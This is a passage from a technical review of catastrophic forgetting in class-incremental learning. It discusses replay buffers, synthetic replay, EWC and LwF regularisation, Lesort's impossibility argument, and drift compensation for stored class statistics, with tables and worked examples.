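The feature-reader model implies that forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are. Tasks that share no patterns should not interfere with each other, and tasks that use the same patterns in the same way should cause little lasting forgetting. Forgetting should be worst between these extremes, when tasks share patterns but use them differently. Masip and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity.

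Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, made tasks less alike without changing their classes. They used a style-transfer network to give each CIFAR-100 task its own visual style, then compared six class-incremental methods on the original and restyled images. Forgetting was lower on the restyled images for five of the methods. The table shows forgetting in percentage points for four of the six methods.

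| Method | Approach | Original images | A new style for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Matches old outputs, stores no images | 49.4 | 23.5 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 59.4 | 26.0 |
| BiC | Replay with bias correction | 42.8 | 16.0 |
| L2P | Frozen pretrained network with trainable prompts | 4.4 | 13.5 |

LwF is the most relevant method here because it trains the whole network without stored images. Its forgetting halved, but its average accuracy also fell, from 50.5% to 48.0%. Chen and Zhou explain that the restyled images of later tasks were harder to classify, so the networks learned less and had less to forget. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on task 1 alone also fell much less.

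Chen and Zhou think different styles lead training to change different parameters. Their index of interference between tasks fell from 73.5 to 56 for iCaRL, but only from 32 to 28.5 for LwF, which seems too little to account for half of its forgetting. L2P's results fit the explanation better. L2P can adjust only a small set of prompts, so every task must change the same parameters, and its forgetting increased.

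The styles also reveal which task an image belongs to. If every wolf in the training set looks like a watercolour and every tractor like a mosaic, the style alone rules out most wrong answers. The network could then score better on old classes without keeping more information about what distinguishes wolves from foxes. Chen and Zhou's plots show features from different tasks forming clearer clusters, which is consistent with either explanation. A probe restricted to one task's classes would help separate the two.

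The gradient calculation for the head shows that the less a wolf image's features overlap with those of tractors, the less training on tractors changes its logits. Old classes can therefore be far from the new ones and still keep their outputs. The result is compatible with the out-of-distribution account, because that account describes the state old classes end up in more than how they got there. It only seems to predict more forgetting when tasks are less alike, since old classes would then be less familiar.

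### Where the two accounts meet

In the asphalt example, the uninformative pattern ends up at a right angle to the new readout. If this happens to all the patterns in an old class, the class's average features have no component along the new readouts, which is the definition of out-of-distribution given earlier. An old pattern that keeps its role also keeps a component in that direction. The feature-level account therefore gives the same result as the out-of-distribution account when old patterns are uninformative about the new classes. It also predicts exceptions, such as tanks when the network is learning tractors.

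The accounts differ over what happens to old features outside the active subspace. According to the decay theorem, only weight decay changes them once the network is in its late, collapsed state. But patterns in the transformer faded without any weight decay, and almost all task-specific information disappeared in the experiments of Hess and colleagues with very little weight decay. Both results suggest that the loss degrades old features more than the theorem predicts.

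They do not refute the theorem, since the damage could have happened before that late state or inside S. One could check this by regularly probing only the directions outside S, both in the network that learned the old classes and in one that never saw them. If the first network's advantage vanished early and then stayed constant, the theorem could still describe the late phase. If the advantage declined steadily during training without weight decay, that would count against the theorem.

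Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. Allocated capacity counts a pattern's overlap with every other pattern, whether or not the two occur in the same image. If the main wolf pattern comes to overlap more with a tractor pattern, its capacity falls. This would not affect a probe that separates wolves from foxes, since neither animal's images contain the tractor pattern. But a classifier that also has to recognise tractors would become less accurate, because every tractor image would now partly match the wolf pattern.

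Davari and colleagues, Hess and colleagues, and Filus and colleagues all tested the classes of one task at a time. Their results show how well the features still separate classes within a task, such as wolves and foxes, but not how well they separate classes from different tasks, such as wolves and tractors, which a class-incremental network also has to do.

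## How replaying stored examples changes the features and the classifier

Replay puts some old images back into training. A network that has learned wolves and foxes and is now learning tractors must therefore keep telling wolves from foxes and also learn to tell both from tractors. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small buffer of stored images keeps the old classes largely separable in the features, but that the network's own classifier needs a far larger buffer to classify them correctly.

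### Experience replay and balanced batches

Lanzillotta and colleagues use the basic form of replay, called experience replay, which has four steps:

1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. At the end of each task, store a fixed percentage of its training images, with equal numbers from every class.
3. In the next task, fill each batch with equal numbers of images from every task so far.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss over all the classes seen so far, and update both the head and the feature map.

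A 5% buffer on CIFAR-100 holds 25 images per class, or 2,250 images by the start of task 10. The network trains for the same number of steps on every task, drawing about a million images per task, counting repeats. In task 10, about 100,000 of these draws come from each of the ten tasks, so the network trains on each new image about 20 times and each stored image about 400 times. With a 1% buffer, it would train on each stored image about 2,000 times.

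Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, write the general objective as

α L(buffer) + (1 − α) L(new data)

Each L is an average loss, and α is usually 1/2. Balanced batches raise α to (n − 1)/n during task n, which is 0.9 in task 10. The table gives the share of draws from each class in task 10 with a 5% buffer.

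| How the batches are filled | Each old class | Each new class |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the buffer and new images together | 0.34% | 6.9% |
| Half from the buffer, half from the new images | 0.56% | 5% |
| Equal numbers from every task | 1% | 1% |

Balanced batches prevent minority collapse, in which the weight vectors of rare classes merge. Drawing each of 25 stored images 20 times as often as a new image gives them the same total weight in the loss as 500 new images. Old and new classes then count equally in the loss, so the best arrangement is again a simplex that includes every class. This fits the neural collapse that appeared throughout the CIFAR-100 run with 5% replay. The active subspace S also covers the old classes, so by task 10 it can have 99 dimensions instead of nine.

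This arrangement applies only to the training images. The network could map the 25 stored wolf images to their corner of the simplex and still map most other wolf images elsewhere.

### A mixture of collapsed and unfamiliar features

Lanzillotta and colleagues start from two extreme cases. Without replay, the features of an old class follow the out-of-distribution pattern described earlier. If the buffer holds every old image, they collapse like those of any other class in training. For buffers in between, they assume a mixture of the two:

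φ(x) ~ π D_NC + (1 − π) D_OOD

D_NC is the distribution of collapsed features, and D_OOD is the distribution of out-of-distribution features. The share π rises from 0 to 1 as the buffer grows.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) follows from the means and variances. Take two old classes with the same π. The out-of-distribution part has no average component in S, so inside S each class mean is π times its collapsed mean. Under neural collapse, the squared distance between two collapsed means is 2βK/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes in training and β is the squared length of a centred mean. Outside S, the old difference between the classes fades under weight decay as before. With D, C, V and v as in the calculation without replay, the squared distance between the two class means after s steps is

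π² · 2βK/(K − 1) + (1 − π)² v²ˢ D²

For the combined variance, Lanzillotta and colleagues use

2π²δ + (1 − π)² (Cβ + v²ˢ V)

where δ is the small spread that remains among collapsed features. Dividing both expressions by (1 − π)² and dropping the constants gives their result:

SNR ~ (r²β + v²ˢ) / (r²δ + β + v²ˢ),  with r² = π²/(1 − π)²

As training continues, δ and v²ˢ go to zero and the ratio approaches r². Without replay, r² is zero and the SNR can vanish, but any π above zero keeps the SNR positive.

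But the size of π matters a great deal. For two bell-shaped classes with equal covariance, the SNR gives a minimum accuracy for the best linear classifier. The last column shows this minimum with all omitted constants set to 1.

| π | r² | Minimum accuracy for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76% |

At π = 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy is barely better than guessing. The actual accuracy could be much higher, because the SNR is only a lower bound on separability.

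The variance formula also doesn't quite fit a mixture, because it treats every wolf's features as a weighted average of a collapsed and an unfamiliar vector. In a mixture, some wolves have collapsed features and the others have unfamiliar ones, and the distance between these two groups adds to the spread of the class. If the global mean is at the origin and K is large, the limit then becomes π²/((1 − π)(c + π)), where c is the constant for each class's variance inside S. With c = 1/4, as in the earlier wolf example, this is 0.03 at π = 0.1 and 0.67 at π = 0.5, while the averaging formula gives 0.05 and 4. Both limits are positive whenever π is, so the main conclusion still holds. The paper's appendix also replaces π in r² with the sum of the two classes' shares, which would make r² infinite when both are 0.5.

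The more serious limitation is that the smooth mixture is an assumption. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that any non-empty buffer preserves separability, but this holds only if any such buffer makes π positive for images outside it. If a network memorised one stored wolf image without moving the features of the other wolf images, π would be zero even though the buffer was not empty.

Their measurements on CIFAR-100 fit a gradual transition. With larger buffers, more of the old classes' variation lay inside S, and the SNR rose. But they did not measure π directly, and other models could produce the same trend.

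They also give conflicting accounts of how fast this anchoring grows with the buffer, so the growth rate is unclear. In one passage, r² grows faster than linearly in single-head models and more slowly than linearly with separate heads. In another, π grows more slowly than linearly in single-head models and faster than linearly with separate heads. For a single head, both accounts could be true, because r² grows faster than π. With separate heads, they cannot both be true, because if π grew faster than linearly, r² would too.

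### The gap between features and output

In their main experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the replay buffer from empty to holding all the old data, and measured shallow and deep forgetting after the last task. They used the same four pairings of network and dataset as in the earlier weight decay comparison, two with networks trained from scratch and two with pretrained networks. Each pairing had ten tasks and was run with three random seeds.

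Deep forgetting fell quickly as the buffer grew from zero, while shallow forgetting fell slowly. The gap between them closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller with separate heads. The pretrained networks showed very little deep forgetting at any buffer size.

The table covers one variant, a ResNet-18 whose features are reduced to ten dimensions before the classification head. The network learned CIFAR-100 as four tasks of 25 classes, with 5% of the old images replayed. Forgetting is in percentage points.

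| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.27 | 26.15 | 26.12 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.38 | 35.07 | 11.31 |
| Task-incremental | 18.45 | 14.89 | 3.56 |

A simplex of 100 classes does not fit in ten dimensions, and the angles between the class means did become irregular. The gap therefore does not depend on a perfect simplex. But the features still lost 26 points with a 5% buffer, so the buffer did not prevent deep forgetting here.

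The class-incremental gap may exist partly because the number of classes grows from 25 after the first task to 100 after the last. This cannot be the only cause, because the gap is still 11 points in the domain-incremental setting, where the number of labels stays the same.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found a gap on CIFAR-100 with three other replay methods, DER, FDR and iCaRL. Like DER++, DER matches the logits stored with each image, but it does not train on the stored labels. FDR also penalises changes in the network's outputs on stored images. iCaRL classifies images by the nearest class mean instead of the trained head, so the gap is not specific to one way of training the head.

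How small a replay buffer can be depends on the tasks. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports retraining on 20 task transitions with buffers of up to 1,000 examples. Every transition needed at most 325 examples to meet the study's 10% criterion for forgetting, and the median was 100. The first 25 examples helped most in transitions where forgetting without replay was worst, although these also had more room for improvement.

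Other measurements support the idea that replay stabilises the features. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) tracks effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations really use. On split versions of MNIST and CIFAR-100, effective rank fell as forgetting increased. Replay kept the rank stable and forgetting very low. This is a correlation, and the stable rank could be either a cause or a result of remembering the old classes.

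Replay can also improve the features without preserving any old ones. When wolves and tractors appear in the same batch, the network can learn features that separate them, which its earlier training did not require. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* calls this benefit co-observation and argues that replay combines it with protection against forgetting. The study uses an ensemble baseline to tell the two effects apart, and very small buffers did not consistently match that baseline. A high probe score after replay may therefore partly reflect new learning.

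### Why the classifier fails

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the output errors to differences between the stored images and the rest of their class. Training pulls the features of a class's stored images almost to a single point, more so when the buffer is small. The features of the other images still vary, often in directions in which those of the stored images do not. With five stored images per class, the differences among their features span at most four of ResNet-18's 512 dimensions.

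If no training image's features have a component in some direction, changing the head's weights in that direction does not affect the loss. Many boundaries between two old classes can then fit the buffer equally well. Suppose the features of the stored wolf images have all collapsed to (1, 0) and those of the stored fox images to (−1, 0), measured from their midpoint, and that a positive score means wolf.

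| Image | Features | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored wolf | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Stored fox | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Other wolf A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Other wolf B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −1 |

Both sets of weights have the same loss on the stored images, but the second misclassifies wolf B. A linear probe trained on all the wolves and foxes would avoid the second boundary, so it can correctly classify images that the head gets wrong.

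Weight decay would eventually turn (1, 3) into (1, 0). But at the CIFAR-100 settings, it shrinks an unused weight by only about 14% during one task, so a poor boundary can persist.

Full neural collapse would leave no freedom in the head's weights. The weight vectors would line up with the centred class means of the training images, and the head would assign each image to the class with the nearest training mean. Lanzillotta and colleagues assume this alignment in their theory of the features, so arbitrary weights cannot also explain the errors of a fully collapsed head. Such a head can still misclassify images if the stored means are in the wrong place, or if the classes spread more widely in some directions than in others.

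With small buffers, the stored means lie further from the global mean than the means of the whole classes. The mixture model implies the same thing, since it puts the mean of the whole class only π times as far out inside S as the stored mean. The average of 25 random images typically misses the class mean by about a fifth of the class's spread, but in a random direction, so chance in choosing the images would not push the stored means systematically outwards.

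To separate the effects of wrong means and missing variation, Lanzillotta and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis. This method assigns an image with features h to the class c with the smallest value of

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the classes spread widely. They built four such classifiers from the features of a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, estimating the means and covariance from either all the images or only those in the buffer.

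| Means from | Covariance from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images | All images | Reference |
| All images | None (identity matrix) | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Buffer | None (identity matrix) | Accuracy drops further |
| Buffer | Buffer | Accuracy falls below that of the network's own output |

The identity matrix weights all directions equally, so the third classifier is the nearest-mean rule that a fully collapsed head would implement. It loses accuracy because it ignores the spread of the classes and its means are wrong. The fourth classifier probably does badly because the collapsed buffer makes the classes look far too narrow in many directions, and the inverse covariance gives those directions too much weight.

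This test can diagnose the problem but not fix it, because the first two classifiers need all the old images. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest preventing stored images from collapsing so tightly and moving so far outwards, but they did not test a method for this.

*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound on how much worse a replay method performs on unseen data than on its training data. The bound separates two similar problems. The first is that a few examples stand in for a whole class, and the second is that the network trains on those examples repeatedly, so its parameters come to depend on them. Storing more images directly reduces the first problem. In balanced batches, it also reduces the second, because each image appears less often.

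Some of the output error is bias towards the latest task. Deng and colleagues also used their single-constant correction to compare replay methods, and it nearly removed ER-ACE's advantage over plain experience replay. ER-ACE is a variant that changes how new and replayed images contribute to the loss. DER and DER++ still led plain replay by about five points after the correction, so plain replay also has errors that a constant cannot fix. This fits the account of badly placed boundaries.

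Deng and colleagues also found that replay can hold down the new classes' logits without much stored detail. Replacing DER++'s stored logits for later-learned classes with a constant of −2 lowered accuracy by less than half a point, whereas dropping those logits altogether had lowered it by about 15 points.

### Why some old classes suffer more than others

Average accuracy over old classes can hide large differences between them, even when each class has the same number of stored images. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then added the other 50 in stages, storing 20 images per class. They tested plain replay and three more elaborate methods, and found that classes with similar initial accuracy ended up with very different accuracies.

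Researchers suspected that old classes suffer when new classes resemble them. To measure the resemblance, they showed the new images to the network before training it on them and recorded the average logit for each old class. For instance, if tractor images already produced a high tank logit, tanks should be at risk of being forgotten. Across classes, the average logit had a correlation of about 0.6 with forgetting. Pushing the features of new classes away from those of similar old classes raised accuracy by up to 2.56 points.

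Similarity predicts forgetting less well as more tasks arrive. In the third stage of Tamajo and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet runs, the same score had an average rank correlation with forgetting of only 0.25. Forgetting was uneven at every stage of every sequence they tested. In 12% of the stages, the network forgot most of one old class while becoming slightly more accurate on another than it was when that class was new.

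They trace these differences to three sources of interference in the gradients of the head:

- The stored images of a class produce a different gradient from the one its full training data would have produced.
- The stored images of the other old classes are unrepresentative in the same way.
- The new images push on the weights of the old class.

The first problem was the best single predictor of which classes the network would forget most, and all three together predicted the ranking better. Controlled experiments also suggested that pressure from the new classes makes the first problem worse. Similarity could therefore matter partly because a few stored examples of tanks are a poor substitute for the full set once the network has to distinguish tanks from tractors. Tamajo and colleagues measured only the last layer, because gradients for the whole network would have taken too much computation,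 so their results do not show what happens to the features.

Large language models show a similar pattern when they continue pretraining on new text. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), replaying a fixed mix of old data reduced forgetting overall, but the sources forgotten most without replay were generally still forgotten most with it. Choosing replay data based on how much the model was currently forgetting each source protected those sources better.

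### When more replay does harm

As tasks accumulate, balanced batches contain fewer images from the new task. In the CIFAR-100 example, the network makes 200 passes over the images of task 1 but only about 20 over those of task 10. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that large buffers greatly reduced forgetting on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, but they also weakened the learning signal from the new task, and the network adapted to it less well.

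*Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay in language models improved performance on earlier general language understanding tasks but severely harmed code generation. The study attributes the difference to code relying on more fragile, highly structured knowledge.

The order of tasks matters even when every old example is kept. In a theoretical model with full replay, *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that learning the tasks with the strongest signal first makes those with weaker signals easier to learn and can help prevent forgetting.

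### Replaying synthetic images

A learner that cannot keep old images can replay imitations of them. Model inversion produces these from the trained classifier itself. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, freeze a copy of the network at the end of each task and train a small generator to turn random noise into images. The generator learns to meet four requirements:

- The frozen network classifies each image confidently.
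- All the old classes appear about equally often.
- The features in each layer have the same means and variances as those of the real training images, which the network's normalisation layers have already recorded.
- Neighbouring pixels vary smoothly.

The generator supplies images during the next task, and the learner then discards it.

Simply adding these synthetic images to training did not work. Smith and colleagues compared average features after training on two CIFAR-100 tasks and found that real images from the first task were closer to real images from the second than to synthetic images of their own classes. The network had learned to distinguish real images from synthetic ones, which was enough to separate new classes from old ones during training. At test time every image is real, so images of old classes fell outside the feature regions that the synthetic images had preserved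 for them, and the network labeled them as new classes.

Their solution removes the incentive to make this distinction by training the features with a classification loss that compares new classes only with one another. A second loss preserves the features that mattered most to the old head. A third updates only the head, training it to choose among all the classes. The table gives the final accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

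| Method | Replayed images | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | None | 8.8% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier inversion method | Synthetic | 10.9% |
| Smith and colleagues | Synthetic | 33.7% |
| Plain replay | 2,000 stored | 24.0% |
| BiC, replay with bias correction | 2,000 stored | 45.9% |
| Training on all the data at once | – | 69.9% |

DeepInversion used the same kind of synthetic images in this comparison, so the gain came from how the network trained on them. When Smith and colleagues restored the ordinary classification loss, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 16.5%.

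Later work has made the images themselves more faithful. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* that very different features can lead to the same label, so an image that the network classifies as a wolf with high confidence may have features unlike those of any real wolf. Replaying it can make the network worse at recognizing wolves, and the next round of inversion then uses this worse network. They draw target features from a stored description of each class and reconstruct an image from them, one layer at a time. This method reached 43.9% on the ten-task sequence, compared with 36.8% for the method of Smith and colleagues in the same comparison.

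Krukowski, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Marginalizing My Dreams*, also model how features vary together, whereas earlier methods matched each feature's mean and variance separately. They report 45.4% on the same sequence, and 33.1% against 32.6% when they split the data into 20 tasks. They label these figures as averages over all stages, but those they list for earlier methods are Tong and colleagues' final accuracies. If their own figures are averages, the comparison is biased in their method's favor.

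Language models can generate their own replay data much more directly than classifiers can. In a small demonstration in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text the model had written itself eliminated forgetting. Synthetic replay is harder for classifiers, perhaps because they learn only to label images, while a language model learns to produce text like its training data.

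## Regularisation and stored class statistics when no examples are kept

A learner that keeps no old images can protect the old classes by penalising changes to the network during each new task, or by storing a summary of each class's features to use in place of the images. Penalties reduce forgetting, but with penalties alone the network never trains on old and new classes together. The most accurate recent methods therefore combine a penalty with stored summaries, and they have to update the summaries as the features change.

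### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows learning in the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. At the end of task A, the learner saves a copy θ* of its parameters and an importance F_i for each of them. During task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

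where L_B is the ordinary loss on the new images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importances come from the old images, which the learner still has when task A ends. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes them as

F_i = E[(∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂θ_i)²]

Here ŷ is a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions for an old image. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The diagonal needs only one number per parameter, but it ignores how changes to several parameters combine.

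For the head weight that connects feature h_j to class k, the formula becomes E[p_k(1 − p_k) h_j²]. The weight is important if old images activate its feature and the predicted probability p_k is not close to 0 or 1. With a feature value of 2, the importance is 0.36 when p_k is 0.9 but only 0.004 when p_k is 0.999. A network trained until its predicted probabilities for every old image are close to 0 or 1 therefore gets very little protection, unless λ is large enough to compensate.

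With the full matrix, the penalty would approximate how much a parameter change alters the old classes' probabilities on old images. In feature space, it would resist changes along the directions that the old head uses and allow changes along the others. But the importances describe the network only near θ*, and they cover only the outputs that existed when they were computed. When the learner adds a tractor output, the penalty does not limit the tractor logit of a wolf image.

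Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on handwritten digits with permuted pixels or rotated images, but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Every task in these tests uses the same ten digit labels, so the network never has to choose between classes from different tasks.

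### Learning without forgetting

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) proposed a method of the same name (LwF) that protects outputs instead of parameters. Before training on the new task, the learner passes the new images through the old network and records the probabilities it gives the old classes. It then trains on the new labels while trying to reproduce the recorded probabilities:

L = L_new − λ_o Σ_k y′_k log ŷ′_k

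The sum runs over the old classes, y′ comes from the old network and ŷ′ from the current one. *Disjoint Multi-task Learning between Heterogeneous Human-centric Tasks* (2018), which borrows this loss for video recognition, spells out how a temperature T flattens the probabilities first:

y′_k = y_k^(1/T) / Σ_j y_j^(1/T)

With T = 2, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the less likely classes also influence training. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses this temperature, weights the two losses equally, and extends the method to many tasks with one distillation term for each old head.

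LwF keeps the differences between old-class logits stable on new images. Whether this also protects them on old images depends on the network. In the one-layer version of Masip and colleagues' pattern model, with the old head fixed, the protection could be complete. Training this model changes the old logits by a linear function of the pattern strengths, and gradient descent makes the function's coefficients a linear combination of the new images' pattern strengths. If such a function is zero on every new image, it is also zero on every old image.

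This guarantee does not hold for a deeper network. Suppose an early filter for rough textures feeds a unit that detects fur. The fur unit outputs zero on tractor images before and after training, so changing the filter does not affect the LwF loss. But the unit is active on wolf images, so the same change alters its output there.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that new images may be a poor sample of the old tasks, and concludes that LwF should help most when old and new tasks look alike. In Chen and Zhou's restyling experiment, described earlier, however, LwF forgot less when each task had its own visual style. Similar images make LwF's constraint more relevant to the old classes, but they also make the new task interfere more with those classes.

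### Lesort's impossibility argument

EWC and LwF both try to preserve what the network could already do. Telling an earlier class from a later one, such as wolves from tractors, is a new ability, and neither method provides images from which to learn it. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, illustrate this with a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, then white dogs from black dogs. It can solve both tasks by colour alone. A penalty can perfectly preserve its ability to distinguish colours, but the network is never trained to tell a white cat from a white dog.

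Lesort's thesis generalises this, claiming that a network cannot learn new tasks without interference if its memory of past tasks depends only on the trained weights and the old learning criterion, and doesn't model the past data. The proof relies on the fact that examples of one class cannot determine its boundary with another. Suppose a plane separates tractors from wolves. If it is moved past all the tractors, both classes end up on the same side. The tractors alone are not enough to tell which plane is right, because both planes keep them together on one side. A similar argument applies to the feature map, since a learner with only tractor images cannot check whether the features separate them from wolves.

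Lesort and colleagues also give a numerical example with one image per class and two features. The old images are (−1, 1) for class 0 and (1, 1) for class 1, and the weight vectors for these classes, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), stay frozen. The new images are (0, −2) for class 2 and (−3, −2) for class 3, and training produces the weight vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3) for these classes. The table lists every score.

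| Image | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Lesort and colleagues point out that the first image now gets the label 3, although the weights for its class have not changed. All four images get the wrong label when all four classes compete. The two errors on new images would have been visible during training if the loss had compared new classes with old ones. Other weight vectors for the new classes, such as (1, −2) and (−1.5, −1.5), classify all four images correctly. The example therefore shows that a learner without old images can't verify its solution on them, not that every solution fails.

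In *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026), EWC reached 30.9% accuracy and LwF 31.9% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. A network would score at most 10% if it recognised only the latest ten classes, or if it classified perfectly within each task but guessed the task at random. Scores above 30% therefore need a fair amount of discrimination between tasks, even though neither penalty guarantees it.

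The condition that the memory must not model past data is also hard to apply, because trained weights can contain a rough model of the data. Under neural collapse, the old head's weight vectors point towards the old class means, and Smith and colleagues generated replay images from the trained network alone. Lesort's proposition doesn't cover stored means and covariances, because Lesort counts a model of the old data as access to that data.

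The supporting experiments used three sets of small images (digits, clothing and Japanese characters) as three tasks of ten classes each. When the test images came with task numbers, EWC clearly beat finetuning. Without task numbers, it did almost as badly as finetuning, while replay with 100 images per class did well in both cases. In the 2019 paper, the penalty strength was tuned with task numbers, which could have disadvantaged EWC in the tests without them. The thesis used the best of eight strengths for each model and reached the same conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with the 30.9% on CIFAR-100, though differences in the data, the penalty strength and the code could all contribute.

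### Features that separate classes of different tasks

Even a network that forgets nothing can lack the features it needs to distinguish classes from different tasks. In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) compared two replay methods to measure how much this lowers accuracy. One used cross-entropy over all the classes seen so far. The other used a separate cross-entropy for each task, so it trained the network to distinguish classes within a task, such as wolves and foxes, but not classes from different tasks, such as wolves and tractors. Both then froze the features and retrained the head on equal numbers of images from each class. The table gives the final accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

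| Images kept per old class | Features trained across tasks | Features trained within tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| All | 66.8% | 56.6% |

In the last row, the old images stay in the training data, so forgetting cannot explain the ten-point gap. With 20 tasks the gap was 15 points, because more pairs of classes were never compared in training. Features never trained to tell tasks apart still supported 56.6% accuracy once the head could compare all the classes. Evidently, many features that separate wolves from foxes also help separate wolves from tractors.

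The growing number of classes inflates the usual measure of forgetting, so Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues propose cumulative forgetting. This measure tracks accuracy on all the classes of the first k tasks together, and the network chooses only among those classes. With 20 images per class, the usual measure gave 28.8 points of forgetting and the cumulative one gave 0.4. They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning.

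The cumulative measure probably understates forgetting, because it first records accuracy on tasks 1 to 5 after task 5, when the network may already have forgotten much of task 1. With only two stored images per class, cumulative forgetting was 4.0 points, while the usual measure gave 81.6. The gap between 66.8% and 56.6% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one defines forgetting.

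### How stored means and covariances go stale

A learner can train a head over all the classes without old images if it has a rough estimate of where each class's features lie. At the end of each task, it can compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of each class's features, then delete the images. Later it can use a nearest-mean classifier, or draw feature vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance and train the head on them.

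These summaries can be large. A covariance matrix for ResNet-18's 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, which take up as much space as about 171 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images when stored as 32-bit numbers. Where memory is the constraint, storing images could be the better choice. Avoiding keeping people's actual pictures is a stronger reason to store summaries than saving memory.

The summaries stay accurate only as long as the feature map doesn't change. Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, avoid the problem with fixed, untrained features, which are competitive over 10 to 20 tasks and well ahead over 50 or more. If the feature map keeps learning, the stored wolf mean gradually stops matching the features of real wolves. The difference between the true mean and the stored one is called semantic drift:

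Δ_c = E[φ_new(x)] − μ_c  for images x of class c

Computing the old class means directly would require the old images. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) recomputed them all from the full data as a test. It attributes a significant part of forgetting to stale means, which better estimates could correct.

### Estimating drift from new images

The learner can observe drift on the new images, since it can pass each of them through both the old and the new feature map. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) moves each old mean by a weighted average of these changes:

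Δ̂_c = Σ_i w_i (φ_new(x_i) − φ_old(x_i)) / Σ_i w_i

New images whose old features lie close to μ_c get more weight. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses Gaussian weights and also adjusts the covariances. According to the 2024 paper on learnable drift compensation (LDC), a local average gives the wrong answer if training has, for example, scaled the features. LDC trains a map G from old features to new ones by minimising the average of ‖G(φ_old(x)) − φ_new(x)‖² over the new images. It then applies G to the old means.

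The earlier example with three features shows the difference. Suppose the old classes are tractors, tulips and bridges, and wolves are the new class. The stored tractor mean is (3, 0, 0), and the three wolf images have features (2, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 2). Training on wolves then halves every feature.

| Estimate | New tractor mean |
|---|---|
| True position | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| Same average shift for every class | (2.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
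| Average weighted towards nearby wolves (Gaussian of width 1) | (2.0, −0.3, −0.3) |
| Linear map fitted to the wolves | (1.5, 0, 0) |

Scaling is a realistic case because, by the decay theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues, weight decay scales old features outside the active subspace.

Xu and Krawczyk's method, BiCyc, learns two maps during the new task itself. A maps old features to new ones and D maps new features to old ones. The first part of the loss aligns the two spaces:

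‖D(φ_new(x)) − φ_old(x)‖² + ‖A(φ_old(x)) − φ_new(x)‖²

The first term trains both D and the feature map, so it limits how far the features can change in ways D cannot translate back. The second trains only A. If it also trained the feature map, the new features would adapt to A, when A should adapt to them. Xu and Krawczyk report sharp drops in accuracy when they allowed this. Another part of the loss trains A and D to undo each other, so that A(D(z)) and D(A(z)) are close to z. This discourages A from merging directions that were distinct. After training, the learner draws samples from each old class's Gaussian, sends them through A, and computes a new mean and covariance.

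On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the same pipeline scored 46.8% without alignment or the return condition, 49.4% with alignment alone, 47.8% with the return condition alone, and 50.6% with both.

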